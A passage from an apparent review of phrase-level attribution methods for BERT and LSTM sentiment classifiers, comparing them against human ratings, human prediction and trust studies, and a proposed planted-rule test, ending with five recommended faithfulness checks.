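| GradSHAP, an additive gradient method | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phrase fed alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Removal from the full text | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

For BERT, the scores from Sampling and Occlusion, which averages a phrase's effect over rewritten contexts, had the highest correlation with the ratings. For the LSTM, running the model on each phrase alone did equally well. The ratings also suit Sampling and Occlusion, since both set aside the phrase's context. GradSHAP reached a correlation of 0.60 without modelling how words combine, so most of the agreement seems to require only the right word scores.

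This test measures plausibility, how sensible the scores look to people. Suppose a classifier ignores "not" and scores "not bad" at −3. A faithful method reports −3, although people would rate the phrase as neutral or mildly positive. A method that reports +1 agrees better with human ratings but hides the classifier's fault. The worse the classifier, the more a faithful explanation should disagree with human ratings. A correlation of 0.66 doesn't show whether the method or the classifier causes the remaining disagreement.

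Other results support treating the two properties separately. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with the overlap between highlighted tokens and human annotations, using about 400 examples for each of three language models. The correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04, though a correlation below about 0.14 could go undetected in samples of this size. Sun and colleagues found that single tokens often matched human annotations less well than random tokens did, yet single tokens were the most effective type of explanation for changing the model's prediction.

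### Asking people to predict or to trust the classifier

Another way to involve people is to ask them to guess the classifier's label. Chen and colleagues did this for an LSTM, showing nine annotators 100 IMDb reviews, each with the highest-scoring word or phrase from several methods. The guesses matched the LSTM's label in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 56% with Kernel SHAP. HEDGE's four-point lead over LIME could be due to chance. Kernel SHAP's poor result may partly reflect sampling error, which is large for long reviews.

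The annotators could also read the review. Someone who ignored the highlights and always judged the sentiment correctly would match the LSTM about 87% of the time, which was the LSTM's accuracy. With HEDGE, the annotators matched BERT only 75% of the time, although BERT's accuracy in this study was 97%, so they evidently did use the highlights.

A more serious problem is that an explanation can reveal the label without describing how the classifier reached it. If a method looked up the prediction and highlighted any word with the same sentiment, people would guess almost every label correctly. A better test would ask people to predict the classifier's output after the text changes. For example, people who had seen the scores for "Not bad overall" would predict the output for "bad overall". Their predictions would be checked against the classifier's actual output, and knowing the label of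 the original review would help them little.

Jin and colleagues asked people to rank explanations by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, Sampling and Occlusion ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP (p < 0.001) and agglomerative contextual decomposition (p < 0.05). But the explanations all described the same predictions by an equally reliable classifier, so the differences in trust came only from their content and presentation. The ranking doesn't show that people trusted BERT when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. Sun argues more generally that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, and that an unfaithful one can create unjustified confidence.

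### Planting a rule in the classifier

None of these tests compares the scores with a known correct explanation. Researchers can create one by training a classifier to follow a rule they choose. Jin and colleagues came close when they trained an LSTM on reversed labels for isolated words. Scores from running phrases alone then had a correlation of only 0.09 with human phrase ratings, while those from Sampling and Occlusion stayed above 0.55. This shows that the sampled contexts protect the scores from a planted quirk, but not that the method can find a planted rule, and the comparison was still with human ratings. The artificial AND and OR models described earlier have known rules, but they have 11 yes-or-no inputs and no grammar.

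A suitable test for phrase scores would plant a combination of words. Suppose the training reviews contain "purple" and "ladders" at random, with no effect on the label when only one is present, but every review with the phrase "purple ladders" has a positive label. In a second set of training reviews, each word separately is weak evidence of a positive label. With invented log-odds, the two classifiers might behave like this:

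| Measurement | Combination rule | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| "purple" alone | 0 | +2 |
| "ladders" alone | 0 | +2 |
| "purple ladders" | +4 | +4 |
| Shapley value of each word | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction at the phrase | 4 | 0 |

The words have the same Shapley values in both classifiers, so word scores alone can't pass this test. A tree of phrase scores passes if it shows the interaction in the first classifier and none in the second. A third version would put the two words in different clauses, and the interaction should then appear only where the clauses join.

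Before scoring anything, the researcher must check that the classifier learned the intended rule by adding "purple" and "ladders", separately and together, to several hundred new reviews. If "purple" raises the output by itself, the scores should be compared with the measured effects instead of the intended ones. The test would also expose the weakness of human ratings, since people would see nothing positive in "purple ladders" and would mark the correct explanation as wrong. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good scores for rules that a network learns from ordinary reviews, which may be weaker and overlap. But a method that misses a strong, simple rule is unlikely to do better on those.

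### A minimum set of checks

Anyone who publishes or relies on phrase scores could reasonably start with these checks:

1. **Seeds.** Repeat sampled scores with five seeds. Drop any phrase whose sign changes, and report how many of the top five phrases two runs share.
2. **Unused coalitions.** For additive scores, run the classifier on coalitions left out of the calculation and compare the outputs with the predicted sums.
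3. **Deletion.** Delete the highest-scoring phrase and every other stretch of the same length, using two removal methods.
4. **Wording.** Replace one neutral word, keep the tree fixed, and report the change in the output beside the change in the scores.
5. **A planted rule.** Before adopting a method, test it on a classifier with a known combination rule and on one that only adds up the same words.

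GrammarSHAP, which still lacks a quantitative test of faithfulness, would need all five, with the second applied separately at each level of the tree.

The deletion check takes little computation. A 20-word sentence contains 17 four-word stretches, so testing each with two removal methods takes 34 runs of the classifier, plus one on the full text. One sentence is too little evidence, because a stretch chosen at random would have the largest effect about 6% of the time. Over 100 such sentences, random choices would have the largest effect in about six, so a scoring method whose chosen phrase does so in 30 is clearly finding text that the classifier uses.
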